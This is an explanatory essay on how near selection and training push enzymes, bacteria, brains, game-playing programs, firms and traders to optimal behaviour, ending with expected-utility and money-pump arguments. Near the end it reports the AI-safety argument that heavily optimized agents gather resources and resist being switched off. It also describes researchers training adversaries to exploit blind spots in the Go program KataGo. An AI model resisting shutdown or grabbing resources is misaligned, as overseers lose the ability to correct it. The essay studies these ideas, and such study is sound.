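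*Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (2014) suggests that faster enzymes mostly gave too little advantage for selection to favour them. If one enzyme causes 1% of the total delay in a chain of reactions, doubling its speed makes the whole chain only 0.5% faster, and even an infinitely fast version would make it only 1% faster. Selection for speed therefore fades long before such an enzyme reaches its physical limit.

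The limit may also be out of reach for many enzymes, because some reactions are chemically harder than others. According to *How far can you go?* (2026), an enzyme used to make the diabetes drug sitagliptin still catalyzes only about 25 reactions per second after engineers improved it many thousandfold. So the factor of 1,000 to 10,000 is an upper bound on the gap, and the true gap could be much smaller.

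### Bacteria that evolved to a predicted optimum

Erez Dekel and Uri Alon went further in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein* (2005) by predicting an optimum and then letting bacteria evolve towards it. *E. coli* makes a group of proteins, called Lac, to feed on the sugar lactose. Making them uses resources that could go into growth. Dekel and Alon measured this cost by switching the genes on artificially when there was no lactose, and measured the benefit by adding lactose. Write Z for the amount of Lac protein, relative to the normal amount with the genes fully on, and L for the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre. The proteins then change the growth rate by a fraction

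0.17ZL/(L + 0.4) − 0.02Z/(1 − Z/1.8).

The first term is the benefit. The second is the cost, which rises ever more steeply as the cell makes more protein. Growth is fastest when one more unit of protein costs exactly as much as it brings in, which happens at

Z = 1.8(1 − √(0.02(L + 0.4)/(0.17L))).

This gives 0.42 for a lactose concentration of 0.1, 1.00 for 0.6 and 1.16 for 5. Below about 0.05, the best amount is none.

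Dekel and Alon then grew bacteria at several lactose concentrations, with the genes always switched on. Within a few hundred generations, the populations evolved to make the predicted amounts of protein. Those grown without lactose stopped making the proteins. According to the formula, a population that makes 10% too much or too little protein at a lactose concentration of 0.6 grows only about 0.1% more slowly than the best one, so a population near the optimal protein level is even nearer, in percentage terms, to the optimal growth rate.

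Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues (2011), in *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, ran a similar test without relying on a formula. They used one compound that switches the Lac genes on but is not food, and another that is food but does not switch them on. They could then vary production and food separately and find the best combination directly from measured growth rates. At low production, the growth lost to making the Lac proteins and the growth gained from them both rose more steeply than the usual model predicted.

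Poelwijk and colleagues evolved populations of bacteria for about 800 generations. With plenty of food and no switching compound, the bacteria reached the best production level in about 200 generations. With a trace of the compound, they took more than 600, because they already had some of the benefit and the selection coefficient was 0.013 instead of 0.055. Populations that had to reduce useless production began adapting several hundred generations later than those that had to increase production, even though the advantage was at least as large. The researchers suggest that this delay occurred because many mutations can disable the mechanism that keeps the genes off, but few can lower production when the genes are on.

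Some populations alternated between conditions that favored high production and conditions that favored low production. They changed their overall production but did not evolve a better response to the switching compound. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the trade-off between the two conditions, which left little to gain from a different response.

Other proteins show the same fine adjustment. The review *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* (2012) describes experiments in which researchers varied how much of the enzyme ATPase *E. coli* makes. The bacteria grew fastest at the natural level.

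### The brain's use of energy

Whether the human brain is near-optimal is much harder to settle. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the lowest that physics allows for its size. Cannell wanted to know how far AI could improve after matching the brain. If the brain is already near the limit, there is little room for better hardware to produce a sudden leap.

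The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy suited to single electrons. Cannell holds that a reliable bit needs up to 1 eV, because random heat would otherwise flip it too often. The essay then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass the bit along and spend 0.1 to 1 eV each time. That gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about what wires in computer chips use. The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, which carries about 10 bits per second on average, so its signals would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell estimates a similar minimum for the computation in synapses, the connections between neurons. The essay puts the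 brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes nearly every step. A computer may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but in principle it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only the 0.02 eV has to become heat. Cannell estimated about 6,000 eV for a multiplication with 8-bit precision, but he assumed that the device represents numbers with large groups of electrons, as a synapse does with ions. A digital device could in principle use less than 0.32 eV. Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

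Others criticized the model of the wire. Cannell helped fund a prize for the best technical arguments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, it rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's limit does not apply to each tile.

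A commenter called spxtr tested the claim on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal going in, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second. The heat is then

0.906 W / (160 × 10⁹ bits per second × 100,000 mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre,

less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. This refutes the figure as a law about all wires. It doesn't tell us whether a brain could use such wires, since a cable of this type is about two centimetres thick and thinner ones lose more energy.

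Cannell replied that the claim had always been only about conventional, irreversible computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat. In Cannell's view, these include brains and all the computers we know how to build. Reversible computers could do better but may never be practical. Cannell conceded that the essay should have used the phrase "limits for conventional computation" throughout.

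The gap between neurons and the thermodynamic minimum itself is much larger. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that computation in the human cortex uses only about 0.1 watts, and communication 35 times as much. They found that a neuron's computation still uses about 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy.

| What the brain is compared with | Estimated excess energy use |
|---|---|
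| Conventional computers of the same size (Cannell) | up to about 10 times |
| Conventional computers of any size (Cannell) | a few powers of ten |
| The thermodynamic minimum for a neuron's computation (Levy and Calvert) | about 100 million times |

These estimates are largely compatible because they use different feasible sets. A device at the thermodynamic minimum would have to run extremely slowly, and nobody knows how to build one that does the work of a brain. But part of the dispute is about physics. If Byrnes is right about wires, Cannell's limit is doubtful even for conventional computers, and its agreement with real chips reflects how engineers build them. The contest's organizer had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but ended up "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. The organizer still considered many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs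 sensible.

### Games with a perfect player

Some games allow an exact test. A chess tablebase is a complete list of positions with few pieces, together with the result of perfect play from each. A computer builds it by starting from every checkmate and working backwards. Tablebases now cover all of the several hundred trillion positions with up to seven pieces. They have exposed mistakes by very good players. In the late 1970s, the grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen against a computer's rook from a position that can be won within 31 moves with perfect play, and he failed to win in 50.

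In 2021, Rejwana Haque and colleagues compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with endgame tablebases. The network's first choice of move sometimes threw away a win or a draw, even with very few pieces on the board. Searching ahead removed most of these mistakes, but not all. Even a program that went wrong in only one position in a thousand would spoil about 4% of 40-move endgames.

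The most precise result comes from poker. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They produced it by having a computer play against itself and repeatedly shift each decision towards the actions that would have done better. They then calculated that a perfect opponent would win just under 0.001 big blinds per hand against Cepheus, compared with 0.75 against a player who always folds. The big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory bets.

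Go is far too large for such a calculation, but researchers can search for an opponent that beats a given program. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, an open-source program much stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won about 72%.

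The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

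KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings rarely occurred in those games. Its developers later added positions with these rings to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other replaced KataGo's network with a different type. The defences helped against the old attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three versions, mostly with new forms of the ring.

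The contrast with Cepheus comes largely from what each training process covered. Cepheus worked through every decision in its poker game, including those good players would almost never face. KataGo trained on positions from its own play, so its excellent results there were weak evidence of how well it would play in other positions.

### Prediction compared with the Bayes-optimal answer

Probability theory gives the best possible prediction when we know how the data arise. Suppose somebody chooses a hidden number w from a normal distribution with variance 1, and then shows pairs x and y, with y = wx plus random noise of variance σ². The estimate of w with the lowest expected squared error is

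Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Statisticians call a prediction based on it Bayes-optimal. It starts near zero and moves towards the data as evidence accumulates.

A language model can often pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues studied this by training transformers on sequences like this one, but with no noise and with 20 hidden numbers instead of one. On new sequences, the networks predicted almost as well as the optimal method.

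Allan Raventós and colleagues then restricted how many different sets of hidden numbers appeared in training. The optimal predictor for that training weights each of these sets by how well it fits the examples seen so far. With few sets, the networks came close to this optimum. With more than roughly 16,000 to 33,000 sets of eight numbers, they predicted as if any numbers were possible. They therefore did worse than the optimal predictor on the training distribution but better on new problems.

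Such results hold for data like the training data. In 2023, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on several families of functions. The networks chose between the families almost optimally but did badly on functions outside them. General language models fit the theory less well. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues tested several on simple sequences such as coin flips and found that they broke rules a Bayesian must follow. For example, a Bayesian who gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads must also give the flip after it a 60% chance, before seeing either.

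### When selection gets close

Lac production fits the idea that selection gets closest to the optimum when it has few quantities to adjust and each adjustment has a steady, noticeable effect on fitness. Selection had only one quantity to adjust, the selection coefficients were between about 1% and 7%, and mutations of the right kind were common. In Lenski's long-term experiment, by contrast, anything in the genome could change, and populations were still improving after 60,000 generations.

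However, having few quantities to optimize is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting close to the optimum. An enzyme's speed is a single number, but most enzymes remain far below the diffusion limit, probably in part because extra speed soon stops helping the organism. Cepheus had to choose how to play at trillions of decision points and still came extremely close to perfect play. Its method was mathematically guaranteed to approach it, a guarantee that neither evolution nor ordinary network training has.

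The largest confirmed failures involve rare situations and large redesigns. KataGo lost in positions it had almost never encountered. A single swap between two blocks of codons would have made the genetic code more resistant to errors, but it would also have disrupted the whole organism. Both processes had run for a very long time, but KataGo's training had provided hardly any signal about how to improve in those positions, and evolution could not make the swap in a survivable step.

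The evidence is biased toward simple cases, because researchers can usually calculate an optimum only for something like the amount of one protein or a short endgame. Optimization may work best in these cases, so a successful test on one enzyme level is weak evidence about a whole metabolism and even weaker evidence about a brain.

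## Selection among firms and traders

Nobody can calculate the best way to run a shipping company, so economists can't measure how far a real company is from optimal, the way the poker researchers did for Cepheus. Many have argued instead that competition must have kept the gap small.

### From surviving firms to "as if" maximizers

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a manager who doesn't know the future cannot pick the action that will earn the most, because every action has a range of possible outcomes. An economist may still be able to predict which firms will last. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be driving, and a stranger might mistake them for good planners.

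Alchian argued that firms survive if they make a profit, and that for this they only have to be better than their actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also warned against inferring much from a firm's age. Suppose a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. A shipping company that has survived a century of competition may also have been lucky. To judge whether it was, we would have to know how many companies started out and how large their risks were.

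Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit, even if managers act from habit or at random. A firm that happens to behave as a well-informed maximizer would prospers and expands, he reasoned, while any other firm loses resources and survives only if outsiders supply more. As *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out, Alchian claimed only that selection favours relatively better firms, whereas Friedman needed it to produce optimal ones. Stephen Enke had tried to close this gap in 1951 by arguing that where competition is intense, only firms at or near the optimum can earn enough to survive. But competition cannot select the best method if no firm in the industry has tried it.

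### Persistence, copying and entry

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a dissertation he finished in 1964. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that whether simple industry models led to Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the dissertation as an attempt to find the circumstances in which selection would favour maximizers.

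One such circumstance is that good behaviour persists. If managers decided at random every year, last year's profits would give a firm more money but no better decisions. Winter and Richard Nelson later called the habits that carry over from year to year "routines" and gave them the role that genes have in biology. Good routines also have to spread, either because profitable firms expand or because rivals copy them. New firms keep entering, and many are worse than the existing ones.

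A small model shows how much this matters. Let g be the share of an industry's output that comes from firms with good routines, and suppose these firms grow faster than the rest by s per year. Each year they also lose a fraction m of their share, because some forget their routines and because worse firms enter. Then

dg/dt = sg(1 − g) − mg, which settles at g = 1 − m/s.

This is the balance between mutation and selection again. If good firms grow 5% a year faster than others (s = 5%) and m is 3%, their share settles at 40%, however long competition continues. If m is larger than s, good routines disappear.

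Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that firms are especially bad at keeping and passing on what works. They vary, and competition selects among them, but they cannot replicate themselves. A bacterium divides into two almost identical cells, whereas a company's new division may lack whatever made the parent successful, because a company consists of particular people. Under the Price equation, selection has little lasting effect if offspring do not resemble their parents. Gwern reasons that if companies could copy themselves, the descendants of one exceptional firm would by now dominate most industries.

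Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. But imitators often cannot tell which of a successful firm's habits made it successful. Bankruptcy does not help much either, because a firm makes millions of decisions and its failure does not reveal which were wrong.

Even with perfect copying, competition may eliminate firms that maximize profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed this in 1999 for firms with uncertain earnings, and *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains why. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will ruin it. Suppose that 30% of years are bad, that five bad years in a row use up the reserve, and that any good year refills it. The firm then lasts about 590 years on average. Firms that hold back more of their earnings have some chance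 of surviving forever, so after a very long time nearly all the survivors could be firms that don't maximize profit.

Prices also complicate selection because they change as firms grow. A fuel-saving ship has its greatest advantage when fuel is expensive, but if such ships become common, fuel may become cheap. In 2002 Blume and Easley showed that such price effects can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones, and that the industry may never reach a stable state.

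### How much firms differ

Competition does not remove bad firms quickly enough to make those that remain in an industry about equally productive. In a 2011 review, Chad Syverson reported that in a typical narrow US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.9 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. A plant's lead over its industry shrinks by 20% to 40% a year on average. Measurement error accounts for some of that decline, but the decline still suggests that good performance is only moderately persistent.

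In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated how much such differences reduce output. If workers and machines moved to wherever they added the most value, one more worker would add about the same value at every plant. Hsieh and Klenow found large gaps between plants. If China and India had reduced these gaps to the US level, China's factories would have produced 30–50% more from the same inputs, and India's 40–60% more. Removing the gaps entirely would have added 30–43% even in the United States.

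Economists have since questioned how much of this difference in productivity is real. Most data record revenue instead of physical output, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied products such as concrete and ice, for which they could separate prices from quantities. The plants differed at least as much in physical productivity as in productivity measured by revenue. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures understated their advantage.

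Errors in the data are a more serious objection. Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane estimated in 2021 that correcting for them cuts the potential gains by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States. In 2023 Paul Carrillo, Dave Donaldson and colleagues studied public construction contracts that Ecuador awarded by lottery. Because the extra work was assigned at random, they could measure how firms responded without the usual assumptions about technology. They estimated that misallocation left the result 1.6% below the best possible, whereas the standard method would have given a loss at least ten times as large.

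The Ecuador study covers one sector in one country, but together with the US correction it makes the largest estimates of misallocation hard to accept. However, the study tests only whether work goes to the right firms, and all the firms could still be far from the best way of doing that work.

### The Indian textile experiment

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this directly in an experiment, published in 2013, on 20 plants owned by 17 textile firms near Mumbai. In 14 plants, consultants spent a month diagnosing problems and four months helping managers introduce better practices, such as recording defects and tracking yarn stocks. The other six plants received only the diagnosis. The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices, most standard in factories in rich countries.

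Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% within a year. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by more than $300,000 per plant, while the advice would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more plants. Seventeen firms is a small sample, but the researchers assigned the treatment at random and measured output frequently, so the result is good evidence that these firms had been missing large and fairly cheap improvements.

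The owners had often not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms out, because the better ones could not easily expand, so s in the model was small. Owners gave real authority only to relatives, and the number of men in the family was a good predictor of a firm's size.

When some of the same researchers followed up in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they still used many more than the untreated plants. Common reasons were that a manager had left or that the directors had no time. Losing half in roughly eight years is a loss of about 8% a year, which gives a measure of m. If whole routines decayed at that rate, well-managed firms would have to grow more than 8% a year faster than the others to avoid disappearing. This is a rough comparison, because a firm that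 had developed the practices itself might have kept more of them.

Few practices had spread to other firms in the study, which supports Gwern. But many had spread to other plants of the same firm, so a firm can to some extent copy its routines to plants it controls. US retailing shows the same thing on a larger scale. Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan reported in 2006 that nearly all the sector's labour productivity growth in the 1990s came from new establishments replacing less productive ones, and that new branches of national chains played a large part. Selection among firms can therefore be strong where good firms can add plants or branches.

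### The same price in every store

Large chains make expensive mistakes too. In a 2019 study of 73 US food, drugstore and general retail chains, Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though customers are much more sensitive to price in some places than in others.

Suppose that a price rise of 1% cuts sales by 2.5% in one store and by 3% in another. If a product costs the chain $1, the most profitable price is $1.67 in the first store and $1.50 in the second. If the chain charges $1.50 in both, its gross profit on the product in the first store is 2.4% lower than it could be. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain loses $16 million a year by not adjusting its prices to local demand.

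People in the industry often cited inertia among managers and a fear that different prices would damage the brand. The estimate leaves out any such damage, so the true loss may be smaller. Average prices differed between chains roughly as the model predicts, so the chains were closer to the optimum in their overall price level than in how they varied prices between stores.

Competition does little to correct this habit because nearly all the competitors share it. As in Alchian's race between loafing runners, a chain can give up $16 million a year and survive for decades if its rivals do the same.

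### A betting market

Friedman allowed that outside money could keep a bad firm alive. Whether it does so for long depends on the investors, who may lose their own money if they misjudge firms. Blume and Easley named the idea that markets move wealth towards rational decision-makers the "market selection hypothesis". In asset markets, this usually means that traders with accurate beliefs gain wealth until prices reflect those beliefs. Wealth carries over exactly from one day to the next, so selection among traders avoids the faulty copying that hampers selection among firms. Selection among traders is also simple enough for theorists to prove results about.

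*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) explains the main result with a betting market. In every round, either A or B happens. A ticket that pays $1 if A happens costs q, and a ticket that pays $1 if B happens costs 1 − q. Suppose the probability of A is 0.6. One trader believes this, and the other believes it is 0.5. Each splits a bankroll between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs, so the first puts 60% on A.

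If A happens, a trader with belief b has multiplied the bankroll by b/q, and otherwise by (1 − b)/(1 − q). When we compare the two traders the price cancels out. The first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after A and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after B. The average change in its logarithm per round is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

After 100 rounds the typical ratio is e^2.01, or about 7.5. Luck still matters, because the first trader has an 18% chance of being behind, which happens if A comes up 55 times or fewer. After 1,000 rounds the chance of being behind is below one in a thousand.

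The price of a ticket on A is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If the traders start with equal wealth, the price begins at 0.55, typically reaches about 0.588 after 100 rounds, and approaches 0.6. Blume and Easley point out that wealth here changes exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. The market behaves like one person who treats each trader's belief as a hypothesis and updates on the results.

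In the long run this market can do no better than its best trader. The trader who wins is the one with the smallest relative entropy,

I = Σ p ln(p/b),

where p is the true probability of each outcome and b the trader's belief. Suppose nobody believes 0.6, and two equally rich traders believe 0.5 and 0.72. Their values of I are 0.020 and 0.033, so the first eventually owns nearly everything. The price starts at 0.61, almost exactly right, and ends at 0.5. The two errors had cancelled out, and selection removed one of them.

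### What markets select for

These bettors never spend anything. Real traders also decide how much to save, and a trader who saves more can grow richer despite making worse bets. In their first paper on the subject, in 1992, Blume and Easley fixed the saving rates and found that the market selects for the fastest expected growth in wealth share. Among traders who save equally, the one who grows fastest divides investments in proportion to the true probabilities, as someone with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would. A rational trader who has correct beliefs but is more cautious than this could lose everything to a less rational one.

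Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let traders choose their saving as well. Their theorems assume that

- markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event,
- the total amount to consume each period stays between fixed limits above zero,
- every trader maximizes expected utility, with next period's utility counting β times as much as this period's, and an extra bit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

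Each trader then has a survival index,

ln β − I,

and anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes, in the sense that their consumption goes to zero. The table applies this to the betting market.

| Believed probability of A | β | ln β | I | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.020 | −0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

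Between the first two traders, the one with accurate beliefs wins. But if the third takes part, the third trader's patience makes up for having the wrong belief, and the price goes to 0.5. A trader with accurate beliefs is sure to win only among equally patient traders.

Attitude to risk does not appear in the index, which may seem surprising after the 1992 result. The reason is that in complete markets traders exchange consumption until, for any two traders i and j,

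u′ᵢ(cᵢ) / u′ⱼ(cⱼ) = constant × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × Pⱼ/Pᵢ.

Here c is consumption, u′ is the value of a little more of it, t is the number of periods, and P is the probability a trader had assigned to everything that has happened so far. If j is more accurate than i and equally patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. Trader j can never consume more than the total available, so u′ⱼ cannot fall to zero. Therefore u′ᵢ must grow without limit, so i's consumption goes to zero. The shape of the utility curves affects how fast this happens but cannot prevent it.

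Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, explains the same result through saving and investment. A cautious trader with correct beliefs holds a portfolio that grows too slowly. In standard expected-utility theory, however, one parameter sets both a trader's caution and how saving responds to prices, and the two effects on survival cancel out. Dindo shows that they need not cancel under Epstein-Zin utility, a generalization in which caution and the willingness to postpone consumption are separate. A trader with correct beliefs can then vanish, or traders who disagree can coexist forever. In one case, all traders are rather cautious, and an optimist wins because optimism offsets the caution and makes the portfolio grow faster.

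The market also selects among traders who learn. Suppose equally patient traders all start with an open mind and update by Bayes' rule, but some have more unknown quantities to estimate. They all end up with correct beliefs. But Blume and Easley's formula implies that each additional unknown makes a trader fall behind by a factor that grows roughly as √t, which is enough for the trader to vanish.

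### When accurate traders vanish

The result can fail if traders cannot bet on everything. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that returns $2 for every $1 invested. One trader knows this, while another always expects $3. Both have the same utility and patience, which lead each to save a fraction of wealth equal to one eighth of the expected return. The accurate trader therefore saves 25% and the optimist 37.5%. Both receive the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by 50% each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

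With another asset, the accurate trader could have bet against the optimist's forecast and won. Without one, the forecast never puts the optimist at a disadvantage in the competition for wealth, and it leads the optimist to save more. Blume and Easley say the example is artificial, but real markets are incomplete too. Spending more and saving less was the accurate trader's best plan given the true return, so selection for wealth worked against someone who was doing well by their own standards.

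A growing economy is another exception. If total consumption grows at a rate g and each trader has constant relative risk aversion γ, the survival index becomes

ln β − I − γg.

With growth of 2% per period, an accurate trader with γ = 3 loses 0.06 from the last term, and a trader with γ = 1 loses 0.02. The difference of 0.04 is twice the penalty for believing 0.5 instead of 0.6, so a trader with γ = 1 who believes 0.5 takes over despite being less accurate. Blume and Easley add that the same thing would happen if everyone knew the future, so risk is not really the cause. A high γ also makes people less willing to postpone consumption when they expect to be richer later, so they save less.

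### Noise traders

Economists call people who trade on worthless information noise traders. In 1990 Bradford DeLong and colleagues showed that such traders can earn higher expected returns than rational ones because they take more risk. But a high expected return does not make a trader likely to survive. Suppose traders bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a correct bet returns $2 for every $1 staked. Traders who always stake 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails gain 4% per round on average. Traders who are sure of heads and stake everything on it gain 20% on average, but go broke the first time the coin lands tails.

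DeLong and colleagues suggested in 1991 that noise traders could thrive as a group even if most of them failed. This is true of the coin tossers for a while. After 20 rounds, about 37 of a million reckless traders remain, but together they have 38 times what the group started with, while a million careful traders would have a little over twice their starting wealth. After 40 rounds, the chance that any reckless trader is left is about one in 750. Doubling the group would delay its ruin by only one or two rounds. Blume and Easley trace the mistake to a calculation with infinitely many traders, in which somebody is always lucky enough to survive.

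Noise traders can still move prices, even when they own very little. Imagine that a crash has a probability of 0.1%, and that pessimists who put it at 50% own 0.1% of all wealth. In a market where prices are wealth-weighted beliefs, insurance against a crash costs

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0015,

which is 50% too much. In that market the pessimists' influence would fade as they lost money. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross and colleagues proved in 2006 that this need not always happen. In their model, people consume only at the end, and traders with wrong beliefs can continue to affect prices after their share of wealth has become negligible, because they bet heavily on unlikely events. They also found that moderately optimistic traders can outlast accurate ones if everybody is more cautious than a person with logarithmic utility. Survival and influence on prices are therefore separate questions,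 though Friedman's argument had treated them as one.

### How long selection takes in a stock market

The theorems describe what happens eventually. *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts* (LeBaron, 2007) presents simulations of how long it might take, using weekly returns similar to those of real stocks. In one experiment, where trades did not affect prices, three types of investor had the same correct beliefs about returns but different attitudes to risk. The theory predicts that the type with logarithmic utility will end up with all the wealth, and its average share did rise steadily. But this type took 30 to 40 years to pull clearly ahead, and even after 500 years the outcome varied widely between runs.

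A simple calculation gives a similar picture. Suppose stocks fluctuate by 16% a year, and an investor would grow richest by keeping half of their wealth in stocks but keeps all of it there. This lowers growth by

½ × 0.16² × 0.5² = 0.0032,

or about 0.3% a year. After a century, an investor with the better portfolio is ahead by 0.32 on average in the logarithm of wealth, but chance produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.8. The better investor is therefore still behind about a third of the time. Beating luck by two standard deviations would take about 2,500 years.

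LeBaron also found that when investors' utility is not logarithmic, wealth can flow to forecasting rules that are far from the most accurate. A distorted forecast may push a cautious investor towards the portfolio that grows fastest, as optimism does in Dindo's example. A fund manager who has grown rich over a long career may therefore have good forecasts, a useful bias or good luck, and the record of returns alone will rarely be long enough to tell which.

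## Whether near-optimal agents must maximize expected utility

The theorems about traders assume that every trader maximizes expected utility and show only which traders survive. Many writers on AI safety make a stronger claim, that selection itself produces expected-utility maximizers, because any other agent needlessly loses things it values. If they are right, we can predict a good deal about a heavily trained agent without knowing the details of its training.

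### The axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a utility function. Their agent compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent prefers X to Y if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent if both hold.

| Axiom | What it requires for all lotteries X, Y and Z |
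|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z" |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse |

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, its utility function, such that

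X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o)u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o)u(o),

where P_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. This theorem contains nothing about losses, rivals or selection. It shows that satisfying the axioms and maximizing expected utility are the same thing, so anyone who expects agents to do either needs a separate reason.

### A money pump

The usual argument for expected utility maximization is that agents who violate its axioms can lose money for nothing. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a candidate for a university post in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each change. The candidate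 pays to move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would lead them back to A. They prefer C to A, so they pay once to get C and decline the second offer.

But the dean can arrange the offers differently. He first asks for $20 to let the candidate keep A and end the meeting. If the candidate refuses, he offers B, and if the candidate refuses that too, he offers a final choice between C and A. The candidate would choose C at the end, so at the middle step they would take B, which they prefer to C. Because the candidate foresees that refusing to pay leads to B, and prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, they pay to keep a contract they already had.

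Gustafsson's book aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. A possible loss is enough for that, so Gustafsson does not assume that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. A selection process, however, can act only on losses that actually happen.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes AI systems converge on an architecture based on von Neumann's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for expected utility at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay for Arbital. The argument has four steps:

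1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off by its own preferences than another it could have taken.
2. Strong enough selection, or the agent's own efforts to improve, will remove dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function fits the preferences of any heavily optimized agent.
4. An agent with such preferences pursues goals in the ordinary sense, and will therefore tend to gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off.

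The reasoning works best for a resource that serves a single aim. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Swapping the two would save two more lives and free up $900,000. An administrator who makes every such swap acts as if a life had a consistent price, even if they refuse to put a price on life.

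This holds for the exact optimum. If the hospital saves 1,000 lives a year, the mistake leaves it about 0.2% short of that optimum, not counting what the leftover money could do. So an agent can be near-optimal and still have inconsistent prices, as long as the inconsistency rarely matters.

### Preferences with gaps

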